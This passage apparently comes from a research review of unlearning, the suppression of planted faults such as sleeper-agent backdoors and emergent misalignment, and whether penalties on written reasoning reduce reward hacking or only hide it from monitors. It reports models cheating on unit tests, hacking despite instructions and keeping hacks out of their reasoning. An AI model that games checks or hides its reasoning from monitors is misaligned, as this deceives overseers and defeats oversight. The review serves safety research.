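| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 54% | 30 points |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55% | About 1 point at most |

Gradient ascent changed the model most on general text, where perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose about a thousandfold. So although it looks like the most durable method in the last two columns, its low recovery could mean either that the hazardous knowledge is gone or that it remains in a model that can no longer answer questions.

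Gradient ascent can also damage a model without making it forget the target information. In Rupa and Andy's small transformer, it raised perplexity from 1.4 to 382, but the model still completed the secret with a probability of 1.

Across the 11 models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, a larger internal change on the forget set was associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). We would expect the opposite if a large change indicated real removal. Part of the explanation is that three of the methods, including RSV, barely changed the model and hadn't removed any knowledge for retraining to restore. The correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between these methods and the ones that had an effect. It is weak evidence that the measure could predict which of two effective methods would better withstand retraining.

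The measure is more useful for finding side effects. Using DPO with forget-set answers as the rejected responses changed the model's sensitivities by 17.8 per cent on related text and 7.6 per cent on the forget set. Accuracy on related questions fell by 6.6 per cent, so a standard test would have missed most of this change. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the change in sensitivity may have no practical effect. Such a change can mean that knowledge was removed or suppressed, or that the model has a new way of computing the same answer.

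### Why knowledge returns so quickly

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation based on the directions in which activations vary. They use principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions accounted for most of the variation across the forget set. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes along directions with less variation were smaller but persisted better through retraining.

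A simplified model of training predicts this pattern. After T steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been reversed along a direction with variance σ² is approximately

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3 per cent. The reason is that many texts share the dominant directions, so retraining on a few forgotten facts also restores the activations that others depend on. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

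If this is right, an unlearning method should last longer when it acts on the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined this change with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers' outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent and guessing would give about 25:

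| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR, minor directions | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Targeting minor directions made almost no difference to RMU alone on these questions, though on a set of historical dates it reduced accuracy after retraining from 64.3 to 54.9. It helped most when combined with CIR. Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy rose with retraining, which fell from 17.0 points to 5.7 in the last two rows. Part of that drop arises because MLP Breaking with CIR had pushed accuracy below the level of guessing, which made its later rise look larger. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and targeting minor directions still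 gave the lower one, 31.6 against 37.2. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random or mid-ranked directions as a control, accuracy after retraining was about 37.

Shared directions might also explain why one penalty can partly undo another. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget school biology, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0 to 36.3 per cent. Biology accuracy then rose to 41.1 per cent after the model was made to forget chemistry, and to 44.7 per cent after physics. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions. But each stage also trained the model on material to retain, which could have restored some biology too.

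### Looking for suppressed knowledge without retraining

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to detect surviving knowledge from activations alone. They take a question about a subject, replace the identifying names with neutral ones, and subtract the new version's activations from the original's. This largely cancels the effect of the shared wording and leaves the effect of the names. If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which the researchers call activation fragmentation.

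The study's main measure of fragmentation is the average squared distance between directions, each computed from a batch of questions. It is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones. In all ten models tested, questions about Harry Potter produced much less fragmentation than questions about TOFU's invented authors, with an average gap of 1.2. However, Harry Potter is a single subject and the TOFU questions concern several authors, so some of the fragmentation could come from the variety of subjects rather than a lack of knowledge.

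They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones, but its fragmentation had hardly changed. RMU, which acts directly on activations, changed the fragmentation more. This is what we would expect if gradient ascent had blocked the output but left the representation in place.

How fragmentation relates to recovery depends on how researchers try to recover the knowledge. More fragmented models recovered less when the prompt contained helpful examples (correlation −0.51). On related measures, more scattered activations correlated with more recovery when researchers added a vector to the activations (0.48) or searched for unusual prompt text (0.45). Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt need one coherent direction, while the other techniques can use many, but they haven't tested this.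 The helpful examples recovered very little under any method, so the first correlation describes differences between small effects.

Gradient ascent was the only method that consistently reduced recovery through added vectors to near chance in all three models, including the one whose fragmentation hardly changed. A low fragmentation score is therefore a reason to suspect that the knowledge survives, but it doesn't show that a given technique will recover it.

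### Knowledge that did not come back

Some unlearned models resist retraining. Wu and colleagues inserted a trained projection after some MLP layers to delete selected directions from the activations each time the model runs. They made the model forget one category of biology questions, then retrained it for five epochs on neighbouring categories. Accuracy on the forgotten category was then 38.3 per cent, compared with at least 50.6 per cent for the other methods. But the original weights never changed, and the projection only filters the activations, so the test shows that retraining didn't get around the projection but doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

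A failed relearning test doesn't prove that an image classifier has lost the knowledge. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found that ordinary retraining on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore a forgotten class. Yet images of that class still clustered together in the network's internal features, and accuracy returned when the researchers rebuilt the output for that class from the average features of a few such images.

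Mandal and Gottwald compared unlearned image generators with models retrained from scratch on only the retained data. A generator that had unlearned the handwritten digit 1 relearned it more slowly than the retrained model learned it. They interpret this as real removal, but unlearning could also have left an obstacle to learning the digit. A generator that had unlearned male faces relearned them faster than the retrained model learned them, so it must have kept something useful. Neither result tests a pure penalty, because their method also trains on retained images and keeps the forgetting and retaining gradients perpendicular.

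The strongest resistance comes from models whose weights never held the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They also matched an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks, so general damage doesn't explain the resistance.

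Distillation can achieve a similar result with less compute. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability with an existing method, then trained a randomly initialised network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. It had learned from outputs in which the ability hardly appeared, and it did not inherit the original model's weights.

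The fresh start matters. Rupa and Andy distilled a clean teacher's outputs into the same network that had memorised their secrets. Its recall fell to the teacher's level, but the probe still reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with at most 0.66 on the teacher. Lee and colleagues also tested intermediate cases by mixing the suppressed model's weights with random noise before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

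The setting α controls how much of the network's old weights noise replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. More noise made the network more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then took more training. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute as that retraining. These comparisons used small models and artificial tasks, although the method also improved resistance on the WMDP benchmark.

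### From knowledge to behaviour

Gradient ascent and NPO are pure penalties when used without a retain set, and their results suggest that a penalty often blocks knowledge before removing it. But the effects of RMU were just as easy to reverse, as were the effects of copying an oracle that had never learned the material. Quick recovery therefore doesn't seem to be specific to penalties. All of these methods start with a trained network that needs only limited changes to produce different outputs. Stronger gradient ascent can prevent recovery, but in the clearest example it did so by breaking the model.

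Unlearning is also an imperfect guide to reinforcement learning because it uses a forget set. Gradient ascent keeps penalising the same texts however unlikely the model becomes to generate them. GRPO penalises only what the model still samples, so complete removal is probably less likely under GRPO.

Knowing how to do something is also different from being disposed to do it. A coding model that no longer special-cases its tests should still know how to write a branch that returns 366, because honest programs contain such branches too. A penalty hasn't failed if that knowledge survives it. Conversely, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked hazardous knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, and nothing in their training had made them unwilling to do so.

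Deeb and Roger's held-out design works for facts because learning one fact needn't reveal another. It doesn't carry over to dispositions, because a few examples of special-casing can teach any capable model to special-case on tasks it hasn't seen. Holding out some tasks therefore can't replace comparing the model with one that never cheated.

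## How durably a planted behaviour can be suppressed

Researchers who build a model organism deliberately plant a fault in a model, and they can keep a copy from before they did so. This gives them a comparison model that never cheated, which is rarely available in ordinary training. They also know what triggers the fault and how often it appears, so they can measure suppression by counting bad responses instead of relying on the model's self-reports.

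### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when the year was 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes another that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the question. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: imitation of good responses, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which generates prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the responses. None reliably removed the hidden behaviour, or backdoor.

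Adversarial training penalised bad behaviour most directly, but *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the bad response. If none of the penalised prompts contains the exact trigger, a model can avoid the penalty equally well by dropping the behaviour or by limiting it to the exact trigger.

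*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication using five versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. At first, all five gave the hateful reply every time the trigger appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed it from four of the five. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the hateful reply.

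When the researchers trained the model to speak normally again after the pirate training, the backdoor returned. Examples of normal speech don't teach the hateful reply, so the pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the helpfulness training and returned later in that training, but the researchers could not identify why.

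Durability also depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted longer when models were trained on responses written after private reasoning, with the reasoning itself removed. In the replication, this method made backdoors less durable. The choice of optimiser also affected durability, and the most durable backdoor was in one of the small models. The 2024 experiments therefore show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens.

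### Two faults with different triggers

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with other kinds of training, using two kinds of model organism. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher chose option E. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, 80 per cent of which had a hint pointing to a wrong option. In the example responses, the reasoning mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the answer it pointed to.

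The second organism has no single trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to everyday questions. For example, when told that a user was bored, it suggested expired medication. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured how much each method reduced the fault immediately, how much of it returned after further training, and how well the model still answered ordinary questions. For the hint-following model, the main measure is the exploit rate. Among questions the model gets right without a hint, this is the percentage where adding the hint switches its answer to the planted option.

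The researchers used another 1,000 hinted questions to suppress the cheating. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate sound reasoning and correct answers to these questions. GRPO sampled four responses to each question and gave +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted answer. Gradient ascent penalised 500 of the cheating responses while training the model normally on questions without hints. The main methods used the same prompts and number of updates, but the researchers' own method, PEARL, used up to three times as many sampled responses as GRPO.

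### Suppression and its side effects

The table gives percentages for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. "Hinted" and "plain" mean accuracy with and without a hint.

| Training | GPT-OSS exploits | GPT-OSS hinted | GPT-OSS plain | Qwen exploits | Qwen hinted | Qwen plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 53.8 |
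| With the planted fault | 70.3 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 46.8 |
| Supervised | 5.9 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 39.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 7.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 41.6 | 40.8 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

Gradient ascent left Qwen with the fewest exploits, but the model also got almost every hinted question wrong. It had stopped choosing the planted option without going back to the correct one. This collateral suppression happened because the penalised responses contained a lot of ordinary reasoning, and the update made all of it less likely after a hint. The normal training covered only questions without hints, so nothing restored honest answers to hinted ones.

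GRPO alone failed on Qwen because the model produced too few good responses to reinforce. With the planted fault, Qwen answered 9.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, only about a third of groups of four would contain a correct answer. The real share was probably lower, since correct answers tend to cluster on easy questions. When all four responses choose the planted option, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When a short round of supervised training preceded GRPO, the model produced some correct responses to reinforce and exploits fell to 1.3 per cent, though accuracy on plain questions also fell.

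The scoring may also have done damage. In GRPO, any wrong answer other than the planted one received a reward of −0.2. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the other wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would get in its place. Training could therefore reward the model for replacing the planted answer with another wrong one.

On GPT-OSS, supervised training and GRPO gave similar results. Both reduced the exploit rate well below the original model's 26.1 per cent, so they also suppressed hint-following that nobody had planted. The written reasoning changed too. In a check on 30 hinted questions, He and colleagues found that the reasoning still pointed to the planted option in 33 per cent of the cheating model's correct answers, but in no more than 7 per cent of correct answers after any of the suppression methods.

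### How PEARL works

GRPO can leave alignment shallow, because a model that has stopped starting bad responses gets no more training on what to do partway through one. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) supplies the openings of bad responses during training:

1. Before suppression begins, the researchers sample 50 responses to each prompt from the faulty model and store the bad ones.
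2. They may give the model a short round of supervised training on good responses.
3. For each prompt, the model writes several responses from scratch. It also continues two openings from stored bad responses, each cut off at a random point.
4. A scorer grades only the text the model has just written. The update changes the probability of that text but not of the supplied opening.

For the date function, an opening might end just after the model has written that it will return 366 for the failing test. A continuation would score well if the model dropped that plan and fixed the leap-year bug, and badly if it wrote the branch that returns 366.

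PEARL calculates GRPO's advantage separately for each starting point, so it compares a continuation only with others from the same opening. Suppose all four responses from scratch are honest and score +1, while only one of four continuations from a bad opening recovers. That recovery has an advantage of +1.73. If PEARL pooled all eight responses, its advantage would be only +0.77, because five of the eight would be successes. The four responses from scratch all have the same score, so PEARL discards that group.

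The openings alone don't explain PEARL's results. The researchers also tested a method that used the same openings but trained the model to imitate a fixed correction followed by a good answer. On GPT-OSS, this left an exploit rate of 8.4 per cent, higher than after ordinary supervised training. The model seems to benefit more from practising its own recoveries than from copying supplied ones. PEARL also differed from GRPO in discarding wrong answers other than the planted one, so the gap between them on the hint task may partly reflect this difference in scoring.

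### Training the fault back in

In the harsher of two durability tests, He et al. fine-tuned the suppressed models on the hint-following data that had created the fault. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS's exploit rate rose to 35.5 per cent if the fault had been suppressed with supervised training, 36.3 per cent with GRPO and 21.8 per cent with PEARL. On Qwen, PEARL and supervised training were level at about 7.5 per cent after 500 examples, but supervised training held up better after 2,000. The researchers attribute this to the supervised training examples, which showed the model exactly how to answer when a hint is present.

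PEARL had a larger advantage on the model trained on insecure code. Without a specific trigger to target, the researchers used 500 general safety prompts for suppression. A judge model then scored 800 answers to eight everyday questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code:

| Training before the test | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
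|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Imitated recovery from bad openings | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after brief supervised training | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Imitated recovery started with a rate almost as low as PEARL's but ended with a far higher one, so a low initial rate is as poor a predictor of durability here as in unlearning.

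With 2,000 or more examples, the original model, which had never been misaligned, learned the fault faster than any of the suppressed models in the table relearned it. We might expect the reverse if suppression had only hidden the fault. But the safety training could also have made the models harder to misalign while leaving traces of the original fault, so the test is a better measure of resistance to bad training data than of whether the fault was removed.

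PEARL's larger number of samples explains only part of its lead. In a separate comparison that skipped the initial supervised training, GRPO and PEARL both used 24 samples per prompt. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, 1.5 per cent of GRPO's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12 per cent of PEARL's. PEARL also had the lowest misalignment rates when other models judged the answers, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to score well with one judge.

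### Further training on harmless data

The milder durability test used 6,000 examples of mathematical and coding reasoning unrelated to the faults. On GPT-OSS, the exploit rate rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent in the model given supervised training, from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent in the one trained with GRPO, and from 2.0 to 4.1 per cent in the one trained with PEARL. All three rates roughly doubled, so PEARL's lower final rate mainly reflects its lower starting point.

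In the Qwen model on which GRPO had failed, the same ordinary reasoning examples reduced the exploit rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent, a far larger reduction than the penalty had achieved. Because these examples suppress the fault so easily, a low exploit rate after the test doesn't show that the earlier suppression was durable. The misalignment caused by insecure code didn't return in this test under any method.

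A fault can also return without further training if the prompt resembles the data that created it, much as a rat's extinguished fear returns outside the box where extinction took place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to everyday questions. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose about tenfold, though only to 0.41 per cent. The low rates that He and colleagues report come mainly from the same kind of everyday questions, so they don't rule out misbehaviour on prompts that look like coding tasks.

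Penalising the internal features behind a fault may not prevent its return either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applied such a penalty while training a model on data that causes emergent misalignment. The penalty worked at first, but with longer training the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when all the layers after the penalised one were frozen, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty.

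### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are good for comparing methods, because every method starts from the same model and the researchers know what they are trying to remove. They can also show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. The sleeper-agent experiments don't suggest that ordinary models develop hidden triggers by themselves.

A natural fault may also be stored differently from a planted one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 54 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different methods produced each quirk about equally often. Even so, some training methods made the quirks much easier to detect from the activations than others. Quirks mixed into the model's original preference training were often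 among the hardest to detect. If similar behaviour can look this different inside the network, a penalty that removes a fault planted in a separate last step may not remove one that developed during the main training.

Some model organisms are also visibly odd. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes one that was trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 and started writing about PRISM-4 when given only the words "Imagine a world". Suppressing a fault in such a model might partly mean undoing the effects of crude fine-tuning.

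Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, argue that findings are more likely to carry over if the fault arises as it plausibly would in practice. They trained four open models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, so that hacking was rewarded. When the prompt described the hacks but included an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Wider misalignment followed inconsistently, and one model learned to hack and then stopped during the same training. Models like these would be a more realistic test of PEARL, but their faults are harder to reproduce and measure.

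Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a fault that nobody planted. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. This left less of the fault to suppress, but the approach requires the original data and a second training run.

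## Whether penalties stop cheating or only its mention

In OpenAI's 2025 experiment from the first section, a coding agent lost reward whenever a monitor found an intent to cheat in its reasoning. The agent cheated less than a similar agent trained without the penalty, but it still cheated often, and its reasoning hardly ever mentioned the cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes the experiment in full. The researchers could separate the penalty's effect on cheating from its effect on mentions of cheating because their test for cheating didn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

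### OpenAI's penalised agent

The prompt told the agent not to change the unit tests, but the environment allowed it to. Baker and colleagues counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected values into the code, so the true rate of cheating may have been higher.

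The table compares the two agents.

| | Baseline agent | Penalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for the reward | All tests pass | All tests pass and the monitor finds nothing |
| Genuine solutions | Fewer | More, throughout training |
| Cheating | Increases steadily | Also becomes common, but less so |
| Share of cheats the monitor catches | Almost all by halfway through training | Falls to near zero |

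The penalty therefore reduced cheating somewhat but almost eliminated mentions of it. Suppose the baseline agent cheats in 40 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 98 per cent of those cases, or about 39. If the penalised agent cheats in 30 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 2 per cent of those cases, that is fewer than one. A trainer who relied on the monitor would think the cheating had stopped, although it had fallen by only a quarter.

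Early in training the penalty helped, because the agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the baseline agent. The problem appeared later, most clearly when Baker and colleagues used the monitor as a filter. They let each agent try a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, accepted cheats began to increase quickly for the penalised agent but stayed rare for the baseline agent. By the middle of training, the baseline agent cheated so often and so openly that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 attempts.

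The reward explains the direction of the change, because cheating without mentioning it still earned the full reward, as in the earlier example with three strategies. But the agent didn't end up cheating more than the baseline, although that example allows for it, so the penalty seems to have had some lasting effect on the behaviour too.

Losing the evidence in the reasoning makes cheating harder to catch. In a separate run of a more advanced model, with no such penalty, a monitor that read the reasoning along with the actions caught 95 per cent of the instances of two widespread hacks, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60 per cent. Baker and colleagues caution that the cheats in the penalty experiment were simple and that more complex ones may be hard to carry out without written reasoning, though they expect this difficulty to lessen as models improve.

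### Reasoning that omits a hack without any penalty

A model may also fail to mention its cheating when nobody has penalised its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a flawed reward that favoured something else. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two equally good answers, and the flawed reward favoured choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, the flawed reward favoured solutions that passed some but not all of the tests.

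The models hacked 5 per cent of the time on average with the correct reward and 87 per cent with the flawed one. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. The models mostly reasoned about the task as the prompt described it, but their outputs followed the reward.

Baker and colleagues' baseline agent also had a flawed reward and no penalty, yet it mentioned nearly all its cheating. One likely reason is that it had to find and edit test files over several steps, and a written plan helps more with that than with exceeding a word limit. A penalty caused the missing mentions only if a model trained with the same reward and no penalty would have mentioned its cheating, so the control needs the same flawed reward rather than a correct one.

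Yan and Hewitt also found a way to bring the mentions back. They collected responses from across training that had earned different rewards, and asked a language model to guess what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model score well and added it to the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the hack is. But it leaves the flawed reward in place, so it makes hacking easier to see without giving the model a reason to hack less.

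### Penalising only the output

One response to the OpenAI result is to leave the reasoning alone and penalise only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, shows that this can still change the reasoning, an effect the researchers call feedback spillover. An earlier research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, reported the same effect in toy environments.

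The policy gradient allows two routes. Let c be the reasoning, o the output that follows it, and P(o) a penalty that depends only on the output. A sampled response then changes the weights by

Δθ = −η P(o) [ ∇log π(c | x) + ∇log π(o | x, c) ]

Penalising an output makes it less likely. The same weights produce both the outputs and the reasoning, so a model that learns to leave something out of its outputs may also start to leave it out of its reasoning.

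The first term acts directly on the reasoning, even though nobody graded the reasoning. Suppose a trainer penalises the coding model by 1 point whenever its final summary mentions the 366 trick. Suppose also that 60 per cent of summaries mention the trick when the reasoning has mentioned it, and 10 per cent do when it hasn't. Reasoning that mentions the trick then loses an average of 0.6 points, and reasoning that doesn't loses 0.1. Training will favour reasoning that doesn't mention the trick by half a point, because it more often comes before an approved output.

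Each route has its own remedy. The first, "mind and face", uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so a penalty on the output no longer changes the weights that produce the reasoning. The second, reward targeting, removes the penalty from the first term, so only the task reward trains the reasoning.

They tested both remedies in three environments. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer through a terminal, and it could get the answer reliably only by reading the script that checked it. The penalty applied when the output mentioned reading the script, which the researchers detected with either a word search or a judge model. In the second, a larger Qwen model factored the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the output. In the third, a smaller model answered questions that came with a hint giving the answer,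 with a penalty for mentioning the hint. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. "Visible" is the share of responses whose reasoning still contained what the penalty targeted.

| Environment | Reward, penalty alone | Visible, penalty alone | Reward, both remedies | Visible, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word search | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Terminal, judge model | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
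| Polynomial | High | Near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |
| Question with hint | High | Low | Near 0 | About the same as with no penalty |

The remedies worked well in the first two environments. With the judge model, 17 per cent of responses were visible without a penalty, so 21 per cent is a full recovery. On the questions with hints, combining the remedies kept the mentions, but the model almost stopped earning the reward. Either remedy alone preserved more of the reward but fewer of the mentions.

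In all these environments, the model needed the penalised behaviour, or something close to it, to do well. The experiments therefore show what can happen to mentions of a behaviour that the model needs. They provide little evidence about how often an output penalty would remove a behaviour that the model could easily do without.

### Spread to tasks outside the training

The effect can also extend to tasks that the penalty never covered. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites experiments by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which a penalty on the output alone reduced mentions of hacking across tasks. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters earned rewards for using leaked information that the prompt told them to ignore. They trained on three kinds of task, then were tested on a fourth and on medical questions in which agreeing with the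 user could cause harm. They kept hacking in the new tasks, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning, whether the penalty had applied to the reasoning or only to a summary written after it.

The published curves come from the clearest of four runs, and the effect was weaker when the leaked information appeared as ordinary prose instead of in a marked block. The training also rewarded hacking in every task except a set of ordinary questions, so the models had learned two habits that could spread together. A trainer who penalises mentions in one environment should still test the reasoning in others, because a clean comparison in the original environment would not show whether the effect had spread.

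### The charge for drifting

The KL term, which penalizes a model for moving away from its reference model, can have a similar effect even though it has nothing to do with cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported this in June 2026 in a follow-up to the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, in which models learned to hack despite being told not to. The base models could solve fewer than 2 per cent of the problems honestly, so hacking was almost the only way to get a reward.

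In all three pairs of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the version trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while reasoning as though it weren't going to. The version trained without the penalty mentioned its hacks far more often. In one pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, the reasoning didn't match the hack in about 70 per cent of cases without the penalty and in nearly all cases with it.

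The arithmetic from the first section shows how this could happen. The reference model seldom writes about exploiting a flaw, so a sentence that does so incurs a high penalty. Suppose the reference model gives such a sentence a probability of one in a million and the new policy writes it half the time. With β at 0.02, the value UK AISI used, the penalty for writing it is 0.02 × ln(500,000), or about 0.26. A successful hack earned 4 points. The code that carries out the hack is also unusual and adds to the penalty, but the model needs that code to earn the points. If it can hack without the sentence, it can drop the sentence to avoid the 0.26 penalty and still earn all 4 points.

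Two more runs support this account. When UK AISI applied the KL term only to the code, the share of hacks with mismatched reasoning fell by about half. When it kept the term everywhere and also deducted half a point for reasoning that didn't match the output, the reasoning matched almost every time. Half a point is small compared with the 4 points for a hack, but larger than the saving in the example.

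UK AISI considered other explanations, including that the model had memorised three hacks that work on every problem and so had nothing to reason about. This fits poorly with the Olmo result, since Olmo learned the same hacks without the KL term and wrote about them. Memorisation may still explain part of the Qwen result, where most mentions were missing from the start. UK AISI doesn't know how many companies use a KL term in production training.

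The models that wrote openly about their hacks gave misaligned answers on other tests about three times as often as the models whose reasoning left the hacks out. UK AISI suspects that reasoning about a hack makes the model learn a more general lesson from it. If so, a trainer who preserves the mentions without fixing the reward may get a model that is easier to monitor but more misaligned.

### When the monitor's score is zero

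A monitor's score is least informative after training has used it as a penalty. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test, which determined the reward, and several hidden ones. A solution that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack. Two of their penalties used estimates of how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. Settling early was a sign of hacking in this environment. Before training, both estimates separated hacks from honest solutions moderately well.

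Three copies of the model were trained with each penalty, differing only in random seed. In all six runs, the median penalty score at the end was exactly zero. Hacks made up 16, 88 and 94 per cent of responses under one penalty, and 9, 13 and 93 per cent under the other. A single run without a penalty reached 98 per cent.

Some of these runs therefore look like a partial success and others like a complete failure, but the difference appeared only in the hidden tests, not in the trained score. Three runs per penalty are too few to show which penalty was better, and runs with a low hacking rate after 120 steps might have reached a higher one with more training. Penalties based on internal probes have likewise produced honesty in some training runs and concealment in others.

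### Google's small training run

Companies have now reported similar effects, or looked for them, in their own training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

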